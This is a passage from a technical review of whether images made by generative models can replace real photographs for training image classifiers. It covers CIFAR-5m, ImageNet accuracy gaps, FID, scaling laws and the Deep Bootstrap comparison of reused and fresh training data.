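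*GenSyn10* (2026) describes CIFAR-10-style images that the researchers generated at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank to 32 by 32. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 reached up to 96.86% accuracy on these images, although the images' precision and recall were only 0.244 and 0.263. In Wang, Schmedding and Huber's ImageNet experiment, a network trained on photographs scored 71.11% on images from a class-conditional diffusion model and 57.67% on real test images.

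Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, tested classifiers trained on real photographs of simulated injuries. The classifiers' recall (the share of each class they recognised, averaged over classes) was 11% to 45% higher on generated images than on matched real ones. The researchers had hand-picked about 50 clear examples for each generation method, which probably made the generated images easier to classify. They caution that the result doesn't establish why those images were easy.

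The most likely explanation for the difference is that CIFAR-5m used an unconditional generator, which receives no class name, and a teacher model that had to assign a class even to unclear images. A generator that receives a class name usually produces a clear example of that class.

LSGM is a useful comparison because, like CIFAR-5m's generator, it is unconditional and needed a classifier to label its images. The network trained on photographs misclassified 9.9% of the LSGM images that passed the filter and 9.7% of real test images, so the filtered set was about as hard as the real one. This supports the explanation, although the generator and the labelling classifier also differ from CIFAR-5m's. Leaving out the class input probably doesn't make images much worse overall, since Karras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models have FIDs of 1.79 with it and 1.97 without it.

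A rough calculation shows that ambiguous images could add substantially to the error. Suppose one CIFAR-5m image in ten is so unclear that the ResNet18 trained on photographs agrees with the teacher only half the time, and that the ResNet18 has its usual 5.0% error rate on the rest. Its total error would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5.0% = 9.5%, close to the measured 9.6%. Two teachers that disagreed on half of the unclear images would differ on 5% of the set, within the range that Sehwag and colleagues found.

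Damage to the image files is another possible explanation, given the unexplained FID of 15.95 for CIFAR-5m. But Wang, Schmedding and Huber report a similar jump for LSGM, from a published FID of 1.94 to 16.55 for their own sample. Their filter may be partly responsible, but differences in how researchers compute the FID could also produce such jumps. If so, CIFAR-5m's high FID is weak evidence of damage.

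CIFAR-5m could easily have both too many ambiguous images and too few unusual ones. A picture halfway between a cat and a dog doesn't help a network learn to recognise a cat in an odd position. The ambiguous images would raise every network's error on the generated test set, and the shortage of unusual ones would raise the error on photographs for networks trained on generated images. Together, these effects would produce roughly the pattern in the CIFAR-5m table.

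### Separating texture from content

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* isolates artefacts more directly than the CIFAR-10 studies. It used 200 ImageNet classes with 500 images each, and trained some classifiers only on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture, and others only on patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which keep texture but hide the overall shape. The accuracy gap between training on real images and training on generated ones was smaller with depth maps than with ordinary images, and larger with patches.

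Another experiment in the paper tested the autoencoder, which many text-to-image models use to compress images before diffusion and expand them afterwards. The researchers passed real photographs through three such autoencoders, without diffusion, and trained models on the results. The table gives accuracy on real test images, with coarse and fine detail also tested separately.

| Training images | All detail | Coarse detail only | Fine detail only |
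|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| SDXL autoencoder | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Flux autoencoder | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

The photographs and their labels are the same in every row, so only the changes to the pixels can explain the loss of 2.4 to 3.3 points. For fine detail alone, the loss is about 14 points. This is strong evidence that artefacts can reduce accuracy. But CIFAR-5m's generator works directly on pixels, without an autoencoder, so it can't have this fault.

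The same study also found that generated images were missing content. When the prompts contained only a class name, many models produced images that clustered around a few real ones and left others with no generated image nearby. Detailed captions, written by a language model from real photographs, improved this coverage and raised accuracy but barely improved the texture. A set of images can therefore have both faults, and fixing one may not fix the other.

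### A proposed way to find the causes for CIFAR-5m

None of these studies separates the four causes for CIFAR-5m itself. The procedure proposed below combines parts of their methods, but none of them has run all of it. Each step should use the same classifier, the same number of training images and several runs.

1. Relabel real images with the teacher. Train one network on CIFAR-10 photographs with their original labels and another on the same photographs with the teacher's labels. The teacher must not have trained on the photographs it labels, or it will mostly repeat the original labels. One solution is to split the training set into five parts and fine-tune five teachers, each of which labels the part it hasn't seen. Any extra errors show the cost of the teacher's mistakes on photographs. The cost is probably higher on generated images.

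2. Use class-conditional samples. Train the CIFAR-5m type of generator with and without a class input, and keep everything else the same. Label the class-conditional images twice, once with the class given to the generator and once with the teacher. Comparing the two sets of labels on identical images isolates the labels. Comparing class-conditional with unconditional images, both labelled by the teacher, isolates the effect of the class input on the images.

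3. Filter by confidence. Replace images about which the teacher is unsure with ones about which it is confident, first in the test set and then in the training set. If a network trained on photographs now makes about 5% errors on the generated test images, uncertain images probably made CIFAR-5m hard. If filtering the training set hardly reduces errors on photographs, they probably didn't cause much of the training-source gap. Real test images need the same filter as a control, because filtering alone tends to lower error rates.

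4. Inspect the errors by class. Collect the photographs that a network gets right after real training and wrong after generated training. Many confusions between cats and dogs would suggest a problem with the teacher's boundary between them. Errors on odd poses and backgrounds in every class would suggest missing images. *Beyond Real Data* found that a CIFAR-10 diffusion model captured some classes better than others, and that this affected the classifier's accuracy on each class.

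Filtering can also remove the unusual images that a stand-in set needs. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes a more careful way to select class-conditional CIFAR-10 images. The researchers started with 104,000 candidates, kept the ambiguous ones, and chose 5,000 per class to match the real images in variety and in their mix of easy, ambiguous and difficult cases. Training on such a selection would be a good way to test whether missing images contribute to the gap. The gap should shrink if the generator makes unusual images too rarely, but selection can't supply images that it never makes.

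The four steps don't test for artefacts. Researchers could test for them by adding a little noise to real photographs and restoring them with CIFAR-5m's own generator, as Yamaguchi and Fukuda did with EDM. The content and labels would stay nearly the same, so a large loss of accuracy would suggest a problem in the fine detail.

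## How the gap changes with the generator, the dataset and the number of images

CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and fall into ten classes. ImageNet-1k, the standard version of ImageNet, has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million larger training photographs. A standard classifier trained on those photographs reaches 73% accuracy or more. Training on generated images instead has given accuracies from 5% to 75%, depending on the generator and the classifier.

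### Classification Accuracy Score

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced every photograph in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images and called its accuracy on real photographs the Classification Accuracy Score. Shmelkov and colleagues had already used the same test, under the name GAN-train, on ImageNet with smaller generators.

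The table gives their results for 256 × 256 pixel images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's most probable class is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among its five most probable. BigGAN-deep was a leading GAN at the time. VQ-VAE-2 compresses images into codes and learns to generate new codes. Both were trained only on ImageNet, and each generated image's label was the class given to the generator.

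| Training images | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.09% | 91.47% | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 42.65% | 65.92% | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% | 77.59% | 38.05 |
| Photographs compressed and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.90% | 89.46% | 8.69 |

With BigGAN-deep, top-1 accuracy fell by 30.4 percentage points, or 41.6% of the accuracy with photographs. Top-5 accuracy fell by 25.6 points, or 27.9%. The paper's abstract swaps the two percentages, so the often-repeated "27.9% in top-1 accuracy" is the relative loss in top-5 accuracy.

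FID predicted classifier accuracy poorly. VQ-VAE-2 had a much worse FID than BigGAN-deep, but a classifier trained on its images was 12 percentage points more accurate. The rebuilt photographs look almost identical to the originals, yet BigGAN-deep could achieve a better FID than they did at a setting that gave only 39.07% accuracy.

That setting, called truncation, limits how unusual the generator's starting noise can be. Low values give cleaner but less varied images, and at the lowest value tested, the classifier's accuracy was only 5.11%. The best FID, 7.42, came at a truncation of 1.0, but the best accuracy came at 1.5, where the FID was 11.78. Across all values tested, the correlation between FID and top-1 accuracy was 0.16. The correlation should have been strongly negative if a lower FID meant better training data.

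The gap also varies widely between classes. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images misclassified every test photograph of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas. For six other classes, including red fox and strawberry, it was slightly more accurate than the classifier trained on photographs.

### Generators trained on the target dataset

Diffusion models closed much of this gap within four years. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) started with Imagen, a Google text-to-image model trained on a large outside collection of captioned images. They trained it further on the ImageNet photographs, using short class names as prompts, and labeled each generated image with the class named in its prompt.

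A ResNet-50 trained on images that Azizi and colleagues generated at 256 by 256 pixels reached 64.96% accuracy, 8.1 points (11% in relative terms) below one trained on photographs. With images generated at 1,024 by 1,024, accuracy was 69.24%, and the gap was 3.9 points (5%). The improvement is odd, because the researchers shrank the larger images to 256 by 256 before training on them. They suggest that the larger images capture more useful structure, but leave the question open.

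Imagen's outside data may have contributed less than its size suggests. CDM, an earlier diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, had already reached 63.02% accuracy, and the fine-tuned Imagen was only 1.9 points better at the same resolution.

The 3.9-point gap also depends on which real baseline is used. In a second comparison, Azizi and colleagues list the same 69.24% for the classifier trained on generated images, but the ResNet-50 trained on photographs scores 76.39%, a gap of 7.2 points. That ResNet-50 trained for 130 epochs with random crops, instead of 90 epochs with a single crop per image. They write that all the classifiers in this comparison had the same training, but two training recipes are unlikely to produce exactly the same score from generated images. The 7.2 points may therefore include some benefit from longer training on the photographs.

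Images sampled from one diffusion model at different settings usually trained better classifiers when their FID was lower. This suggests that FID is useful for tuning a single diffusion model, though it seems unreliable for comparing different kinds of generator.

*Real-Fake* (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available text-to-image model, to match the target dataset's distribution more closely. It reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on all its benchmarks and a gap of less than 3% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

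The gap has narrowed similarly on CIFAR-10. Images from the best of the four generators that Ravuri and Vinyals tested gave 76.35% accuracy, compared with 92.58% for photographs. In *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025), images from three diffusion models gave 89.2% to 91.6%, compared with 92.5% for photographs. The smallest gap is 0.9 points, far below the 6.0 points for CIFAR-5m. But 92.5% is low for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs (the one in the CIFAR-5m table reached 95.0%), and a stronger baseline would have given a larger gap.

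### Off-the-shelf text-to-image models

Accuracy is much lower when the generator has never been trained on the target dataset. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* tested thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 on its 200 ImageNet classes. With only class names as prompts, training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) gave 45.5% accuracy and training on images from Qwen-Image (2025) gave 9.9%, compared with 73.0% for photographs. Models that scored higher on prompt-following benchmarks tended to produce worse training data, perhaps because a model that follows the prompt "goldfish" closely may produce the same kind of picture every time.

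The most recent results for all 1,000 classes also come from models that were not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Useful*, studied distilled generators, which are trained to imitate a slower model but generate images in only a few steps. They trained a ResNet-50 on 1,281 images per class, about as many as ImageNet has. Accuracy was 8.4% with images from the distilled FLUX.2-klein and 37.2% with images from the slower model it imitates. It was 12.7% with images from SD-Turbo and 44.1% with images from the slower Stable Diffusion 2.1.

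Changing only the first step of the distilled models recovered much of the difference. A small add-on learns to jump to the point the slower model would reach without guidance, and the distilled model then finishes the picture as usual. This raised accuracy to 34.2% for FLUX.2-klein and 32.1% for SD-Turbo. The first step largely determines the layout of the picture, so a fast model that always starts in a similar way produces similar pictures.

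Guidance had a large effect too. In a test on 100 classes, accuracy was 43.2% with an add-on for FLUX.2-klein trained on unguided images and 20.1% with one trained on images made with the default guidance. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* used mild guidance for most models, so some of the decline it found may come from newer models being more sensitive to guidance rather than from what they can generate.

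The table collects the ResNet-50 results for the full 1,000 classes, with roughly as many generated images as there are real ones.

| Generator | Accuracy on photographs | Source of labels | Trained on ImageNet? | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep (Ravuri and Vinyals) | 42.65% | Class given to the generator | Yes | None |
| VQ-VAE-2 (Ravuri and Vinyals) | 54.83% | Class given to the generator | Yes | None |
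| CDM (cited by Azizi and colleagues) | 63.02% | Class given to the generator | Yes | None |
| Fine-tuned Imagen (Azizi and colleagues) | 69.24% | Class name in the prompt | Yes | Captioned images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (Bartkowiak and colleagues) | 44.1% | Class name in the prompt | No | Captioned images |
| FLUX.2-klein, slower version (Bartkowiak and colleagues) | 37.2% | Class name in the prompt | No | Captioned images |

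None of these images needed labels from a teacher model. The two studies used generators differently, so the drop from 69% to 44% doesn't mean that generators got worse between 2023 and 2026. Fine-tuning trains a generator on what ImageNet's photographs look like, while a class name alone doesn't provide that information. A class name can also be ambiguous, so a prompt for the ImageNet class "crane" might produce a bird or a machine.

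### A generated set that beat the real one

On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 130,000 photographs, a classifier trained on generated images has outperformed one trained on photographs. Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, trained a diffusion model on the subset and gave it 768 features of a particular photograph instead of a class name. The features came from DINOv2, an image network pre-trained on a large outside collection. Each generated image is therefore a variation on one photograph and presumably takes that photograph's label.

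A ResNet-50 reached 69.40% accuracy when trained on as many generated images as there were photographs, compared with 77.26% when trained on the photographs. With four times as many generated images, it reached 79.26%. When the generator received only the class name, accuracy never exceeded 68.5%, regardless of the number of images.

This is a real achievement, but with equal numbers of images, training on generated images still gave accuracy 7.9 points lower than training on photographs. If the number of epochs stayed fixed, the larger set also gave the classifier four times as many training steps. Accuracy with the photographs could be improved too. Mixup, a standard technique that blends pairs of images during training, raised it to 81.58%.

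Images generated as variations on real photographs have a further weakness as a stand-in set. Forty variations on the same photograph are less independent than forty images generated from separate noise alone. An experiment that needs fresh images at every step would keep getting new variations of the same 130,000 scenes.

### Whether more images close the gap

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, measured how fast classifiers improve as the number of generated images grows. They used Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Muse, another text-to-image model, without fine-tuning any of them on ImageNet. Between 125,000 and 4 million images, the loss on real photographs followed a power law:

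L = a · D^(−k)

Here D is the number of training images, a is a constant, and k measures how quickly more images help. Photographs had a larger k than any set of generated images. Lower guidance and more varied prompts raised k for the generated images, but even the best combination gave a k well below that of the photographs.

A smaller k means that the exchange rate between the two kinds of image gets worse with size. Setting the two losses equal gives

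D(generated) ∝ D(real)^(k(real)/k(generated))

If k were twice as large for photographs as for generated images, for example, matching the effect of doubling the photographs would take four times as many generated images. Adding generated images would still reduce the loss, but the generated set would fall further behind a real set growing at the same rate.

Fan and colleagues think the shortfall arises mainly because the text-to-image models can't draw some things. More samples don't help with a class that the generator gets wrong every time. For classes that the models draw well, generated images sometimes scaled better than photographs. Classifiers trained on generated images could also do better on test images unlike ImageNet's photographs, such as sketches. The power law broke down beyond 4 million images, and the researchers think this was because their classifier was too small. A larger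 one extended the trend to 8 million.

Bartkowiak and colleagues found that accuracy with the distilled FLUX.2-klein barely changed when they went from 100 to 1,281 images per class. When they used the add-on that makes the images more varied, the larger set improved accuracy.

Choosing which images to generate can be much more effective than generating more of them. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) generates images that are hard for the classifier while the classifier is still training. On ImageNet-1k, 640,000 such images beat the best result from a fixed set of 13 million. On ImageNet-100, 400,000 matched the result from 3 million.

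Other researchers select from images that have already been generated. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) matched the accuracy of training on real images on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, with 100,000 selected images, where other selection methods needed more than 200,000. But it describes a persistent gap on ImageNet, where it trains on selected images together with photographs or uses them to fine-tune a pre-trained network.

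*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (Du, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses a second network to weight each generated image. An image gains weight if learning from it would also reduce the loss on a small set of validation images. A few images tend to get most of the weight, and the simplest version of the method did no better than weighting every image equally. Larger batches and more informative inputs to the second network fixed this, and accuracy rose by 5.49% on average over four datasets.

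These methods suit people who want a better classifier, but they are a poor way to build a stand-in set because the selected images no longer come from one fixed distribution. With deliberate practice, the images also depend on the network being trained, so two architectures would learn from different data and comparing them would mean little.

### How many generated images equal one photograph

In 2024, Geng and colleagues tested whether the real images Stable Diffusion learned from are better training data than the images it generates. According to *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, they searched the model's training data for suitable real images and found that these consistently trained better classifiers. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, extra photographs also helped more than extra generated images.

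This is a strong argument against generating images when real ones are available. It is weaker for CIFAR-5m, because its generator was trained on only 50,000 photographs and there is no larger training set to search for real images.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, tried to put a number on the exchange rate. They started with a base set of n real images, added either more real images or generated ones, and found the amounts that gave equal accuracy. For CIFAR-10, with a generator trained only on the base set, they fitted

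generated/n ≈ 0.88^(n/5,000) · (2.53^(real/n) − 1)

where "generated" and "real" are the numbers of images added. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had learned from a huge web collection, the two constants are 1.67 and 2.93. The table applies both formulas.

| Base set | Photographs added | Equivalent from a generator trained on the base set | Equivalent from Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
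| 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,700 | 16,100 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 23,800 | 63,300 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | 20,200 | 627,000 |

The number of generated images needed to match one extra photograph varies. Starting from 5,000 photographs, matching the first 5,000 extra photographs takes about 1.3 generated images per photograph, and matching the first 10,000 takes about 2.4. With a larger starting set, images from the generator trained on it become more valuable, probably because the generator has also learned from more photographs. Stable Diffusion's images become less valuable, because a larger starting set doesn't improve them.

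The formulas are rough. The last row has fewer generated images than real ones, although Wang and colleagues report that matching real images always takes more generated ones. The rates also apply to adding generated images to a real set, so they don't show how many images a purely generated set would need.

A detector trained in the same study distinguished real CIFAR-10 images from EDM's with over 98% accuracy. So generated images can be very easy to detect and still train a classifier almost as well as real ones.

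Adding too many generated images can also lower accuracy. When Azizi and colleagues added 1.2 million images generated at their highest resolution to the ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.39% to 78.12%. Adding 4.8 million gave no benefit, and adding 10.8 million lowered accuracy to 73.70%. With 64 by 64 pixel images, accuracy kept rising up to 10.8 million.

### Model size and the share of generated images

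*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* gives a mathematical reason for that harm. In its model, real and generated examples have the same inputs, but their labels follow different linear rules, w₁ and w₂. Suppose a share p of the examples is generated. With unlimited data, the rule that minimises the squared error on the mixture is

w = (1 − p) · w₁ + p · w₂

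The learned rule's distance from the correct one is proportional to p, the generated share of the training data, so the extra squared error on real data is proportional to p². If training only on generated data adds 1 unit of error, a half-and-half mixture adds 0.25 and a mixture with 10% generated data adds 0.01. More data doesn't remove this extra error if p stays the same. Training on the generated examples first and the real ones afterwards avoids it.

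The paper's scaling laws show that mixing may harm larger models more. The result is for linear regression with wrong labels, so it describes a teacher's mistakes better than it describes images a generator fails to produce. It still agrees with the adversarial training experiment, in which a weak teacher lowered accuracy more for the larger of two networks.

The size of an ordinary image classifier has no consistent effect on the accuracy gap. The gaps below come from the twelve comparisons by Azizi and colleagues, all with 1.2 million training images.

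| Classifier | Parameters | Accuracy after real training | Accuracy after generated training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36 million | 76.39% | 69.24% | 7.2 points |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 78.15% | 71.31% | 6.8 points |
| ResNet-152 | 64 million | 78.59% | 72.38% | 6.2 points |
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 78.97% | 72.26% | 6.7 points |
| DeiT-B | 87 million | 81.79% | 74.55% | 7.2 points |
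| DeiT-L | 307 million | 82.22% | 74.60% | 7.6 points |

The gap is smaller for larger ResNets but bigger for larger DeiT models, which are vision transformers. It stays between 6.2 and 8.4 points across all twelve comparisons, which is reassuring for research that compares architectures, at least with a good generator. With a much worse generator, the gap might vary more between architectures, as it did between a linear model and a ResNet with the early GAN faces.

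The best share of generated data depends on how far the generated data is from the real data. *Beyond Real Data* measures this with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. If the distance is zero, it is best to generate as much data as possible. Otherwise, according to the theory, the error follows a U-shaped curve, falling as some generated data is added and rising again when there is too much.

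In the paper's simplest case, the best number of generated examples grows roughly as N^0.76, where N is the number of real ones. With ten times as much real data, the best amount of generated data is only about six times as large. The CIFAR-10 exchange rates seem to conflict with this, because a larger base set made generated images more valuable, but the theory keeps the generator fixed, while Wang and colleagues retrained theirs on each base set.

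*Beyond Real Data* found that the distance also varies between the classes of CIFAR-10, so no single share is likely to be best for all ten.

### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest comparison in the ImageNet literature is between BigGAN-deep, VQ-VAE-2, CDM and the fine-tuned Imagen. Their images replaced the same photographs, in about the same number, and were used to train the same classifier in nearly the same way. The improvement in accuracy from 42.65% to 69.24% is therefore good evidence that generators trained on ImageNet became better substitutes for it. The 79.26% for ImageNet-100 is not comparable with these figures, because choosing among 100 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000.

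Comparing gaps between datasets is harder, because the result depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a relative increase in error. In points, CIFAR-5m's gap of 6.0 is far smaller than BigGAN-deep's 30.4. In relative terms the two are similar, because CIFAR-5m raised the error rate on photographs from 5.0% to 11.0% and BigGAN-deep raised it from 26.9% to 57.4%, slightly more than doubling it in both cases. The fine-tuned Imagen raised it by only 14%, so CIFAR-5m's relative increase is much closer to BigGAN-deep's than to Imagen's. Studies should report both error rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

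Generators rank differently from one test to another, even when the comparison is fair. With 500 images for each of 200 classes, the slower FLUX.2-klein model gave 48.1% accuracy, against 45.7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. On all 1,000 classes, with more images per class, FLUX.2-klein gave 37.2% and Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave 44.1%. The two distilled models with add-ons were within about 2 points of each other on ImageNet-1k, but on a dataset of car models SD-Turbo gave 68.3% and the other gave 36.2%.

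The ranking of generators can also reverse when generated images supplement photographs instead of replacing them. Ravuri and Vinyals found that VQ-VAE-2 images were a better replacement for ImageNet than BigGAN-deep images but a worse supplement. The BigGAN-deep images that helped most as a supplement added about 0.2% to top-5 accuracy. They came from low truncation settings, which were the worst for replacing photographs.

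A small gap can hide a fault that matters for research. Accuracy depends only on the most probable class, so a classifier that gives the right answer a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 100%. Their soft-error would differ greatly, which matters for studies that use that measure. Ravuri and Vinyals also point out that a generator that had memorised its training photographs would have no gap, although it couldn't produce any new images.

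## Using the images to study generalisation

Nakkiran and colleagues made CIFAR-5m to compare training on reused images with training on fresh ones. Both networks train on generated images, so the 6-point accuracy gap matters only when someone applies the result to real images.

### The Deep Bootstrap experiment

Nakkiran and colleagues call training on reused images the Real World, even when the images are generated, and training on images that never repeat the Ideal World. For two otherwise identical networks trained for equally many steps, the Real World test error splits into two parts:

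Real World test error = Ideal World test error + (Real World test error − Ideal World test error)

The first part depends on how quickly the network learns from an endless supply of images. The part in brackets is the bootstrap error, the extra error from reusing images. Both parts are measured on test images, so the split remains useful even when a network fits its training set perfectly.

Let G(x₁, …, xₜ) be a network's test error after training on the images x₁ to xₜ in that order. The bootstrap error is the difference between G in the Real World, where the t images are repeats of the same n images, and G in the Ideal World, where all t images are new. It is named after the bootstrap in statistics, which treats repeated draws from a finite sample as if they were new draws from the whole population.

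Nakkiran and colleagues measure G as soft-error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. They claim that in realistic image classification the bootstrap error is small at every step until the Real World network's training error falls to 1%. They stop both runs at that point. A network that has fitted its training images almost stops changing, while the Ideal World network keeps improving, so the gap between them would eventually grow. They therefore claim only that 50,000 images are about as good as 5 million until the network has fitted the 50,000.

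On CIFAR-5m, the Real World network makes up to 100 passes over 50,000 images, while the Ideal World network trains on 5 million images once. Both use the same learning rate (the size of each training step) and the same kind of random crops and flips. Nakkiran and colleagues report the median of ten runs, each with a new random training set and new starting parameters.

### Results on CIFAR-5m

The first comparison used a ResNet18, a vision transformer and a fully connected network with five hidden layers. For all three, the test soft-errors in the two worlds stayed close throughout training, even where training and test error differed greatly. The ResNet18 performed better than the fully connected network in both worlds.

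A larger comparison added older and newer convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG, DenseNet and several ResNets), each trained with three learning rates. Nakkiran and colleagues also drew 500 random architectures, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, from DARTS, a catalogue of possible convolutional designs. Their soft-errors in the two worlds were often within 3%. If that means percentage points, the gap isn't negligible for a good network, since 11% error is over a third more than 8%. The stronger result is that, across very different designs, a network's performance when trained on fresh images predicts its performance when trained on reused ones.

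Two networks, D-CONV and D-FC, illustrate the framework's purpose. D-CONV is a convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters. D-FC replaces each convolution with a fully connected layer, so it has 1.17 billion parameters and can represent everything D-CONV can. Both fit 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but D-CONV does much better on test images. The usual explanation is implicit bias, meaning that many parameter settings fit the training set and training happens to lead D-CONV to a better one.

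Even in the Ideal World, where there is no finite training set to fit, D-CONV does better because it learns faster. Each network's test error was nearly identical in the two worlds. This replaces the question of why D-CONV generalises well with the question of why it learns quickly, which is also unanswered but may be easier to study.

More training images helped mainly because a ResNet-18 took longer to reach 1% training error, which gave it more time to improve before stopping. The bootstrap error also shrank as the training set grew, and with small training sets the two worlds could differ noticeably.

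Random crops and flips similarly hardly changed how a ResNet-18 learned from fresh images, but they delayed the point at which it had fitted the reused ones. They made AlexNet and the fully connected network learn less well from fresh images. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that these two networks are more sensitive to shifts in position because they don't average their features over the whole image. In this framework, a good alteration slows memorising without making fresh images much harder to learn from.

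### Where the two worlds come apart

Comparing the two networks by test loss instead of soft-error would lead to a different conclusion. For a ResNet-18, the test loss differed drastically between the worlds while the soft-error stayed close. Long training on reused images makes a network overconfident, and the usual loss, −log p, is very high for confident mistakes. If a network lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss on that image doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but its soft-error only rises from 0.99 to 0.9999.

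The difference between the worlds was often reasonably small when measured by ordinary error, but less regular than with soft-error. Networks trained with a squared loss also showed some deviations where errors were low.

The bootstrap error can also be large. Nakkiran and colleagues found larger values with few training images and without crops and flips. They add that it can be large when test error falls, rises and falls again during training. They also construct a simple case in linear regression, where each input is a list of 1,000 numbers, ten of which vary a lot and the rest only a little, and the target is the first number. A linear model trained repeatedly on the same 20 examples did much worse than one that got fresh examples.

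They then changed the target to the sign of the first number, +1 or −1, and used 100 examples. Test error in the two worlds now stayed close, even as the difference between training and test error grew. A linear model can match the first target exactly but not the second, so even the Ideal World model soon stops improving.

### What the result says about photographs

Both networks train and test on CIFAR-5m, and they differ only in whether images repeat. Any fault in the generator or the teacher affects both. Even if the teacher had labelled every cat as a truck, the experiment would still validly measure how much performance a network loses by reusing images on that task. The four error rates for CIFAR-5m and CIFAR-10 therefore can't invalidate the result.

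Nakkiran and colleagues write the bootstrap error as ε(n, D, F, t), where n is the number of training images, D the distribution they come from, F the training procedure and t the number of steps. The experiment measures ε with the generated images as D. A claim about CIFAR-10 requires ε for a different D, and the regression example shows that changing the task can matter a great deal.

The bootstrap error may be larger on photographs than on generated images. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a car in the sea. A training set of 50,000 images would contain about five of these, and a set of 5 million would contain about 500. A scene that makes up 1% of images would appear about 500 times in the smaller set, which may already be enough. Fresh images should therefore help most with rare scenes. Diffusion models seem to produce too few of those, so the Ideal World network may gain less from CIFAR-5m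 than it would from 5 million photographs. This is a guess, and other differences between the two sets could have the opposite effect.

### Checks on real data

The main check with photographs is ImageNet-DogBird, in which models distinguish hunting dogs (63 merged ImageNet classes) from birds (59 classes). Nakkiran and colleagues tested various standard ImageNet architectures and ResNet-18s of different widths, and again report similar final results in the two worlds. Because this check uses no generator or teacher, it shows that the agreement is not limited to artificial images.

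It is a much easier test than the one on CIFAR-5m, for three reasons:

- The Ideal World is only approximate. Its 155,000 images repeat almost eight times and are only 15.5 times as many as the Real World has, compared with 100 times on CIFAR-5m. Any harm from reuse affects both runs, which makes the difference look smaller.
- There is little room for a difference. A ResNet-18 reaches 95% accuracy with 10,000 training images, so even a perfect Ideal World network could be only 5 points better.
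- Networks may fit an easy two-way task sooner. Training stops at 1% training error, which could end the comparison before reuse has done much harm.

Nakkiran and colleagues also ran a smaller check using real CIFAR-10 images. They took Image-GPT, a transformer pre-trained to generate images, and trained it further on only 2,000 photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, enough to replace 25 passes over a set that size with fresh images, so the Ideal World needed no generated ones. The fully pre-trained version did better in the Real World than a version from early in pre-training, and it also learned faster in the Ideal World. This supports the framework's account of pre-training, but the check covered only two versions of one network and used a very small training set.

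The best later evidence comes from *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023), which compared reused and fresh data for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-5m, a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet photographs and a small GPT-2 language model trained on C4, a collection of web text. In all three, the curve for reused data followed the curve for fresh data through most of training and then levelled off, as the Deep Bootstrap framework predicts.

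The ImageNet experiment is a harder test than DogBird because it covers all of ImageNet. Its reused set had about 128,000 photographs. Its "fresh" run still went through the full training set ten times, with random changes to the images, so the Ideal World was again approximate. Vyas and colleagues were mainly interested in batch size, and they compared the curves by eye without reporting a bootstrap error. Even so, the same pattern appears with real photographs and real text, so the CIFAR-5m result is unlikely to be an artifact of its generator.

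They credit a 2021 study of kernel methods by Ghosh, Mei and Yu, alongside the Deep Bootstrap paper, with showing that much of what a network gains from reused data comes from the part of training that resembles learning from fresh data. Kernel methods are simpler than neural networks and easier to analyse. Nakkiran and colleagues say that neither part of their decomposition is understood theoretically for deep networks.

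### Mistakes that both networks make

CIFAR-5m probably contains many images with unclear or wrong labels, and both networks will get many of those wrong. These shared mistakes could make the two worlds look more alike than they are.

For ordinary errors, simple counting answers most of this. An image that both networks get wrong adds equally to both error rates, so it cancels out:

Real World error − Ideal World error = share that only the Real World network gets wrong − share that only the Ideal World network gets wrong

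Shared mistakes can therefore only shrink the difference in accuracy between networks. Suppose 10% of the test images are so unclear that each network gets half of them wrong, and the networks differ by 3 points on the rest. The difference over the whole set is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, which is close to 3.

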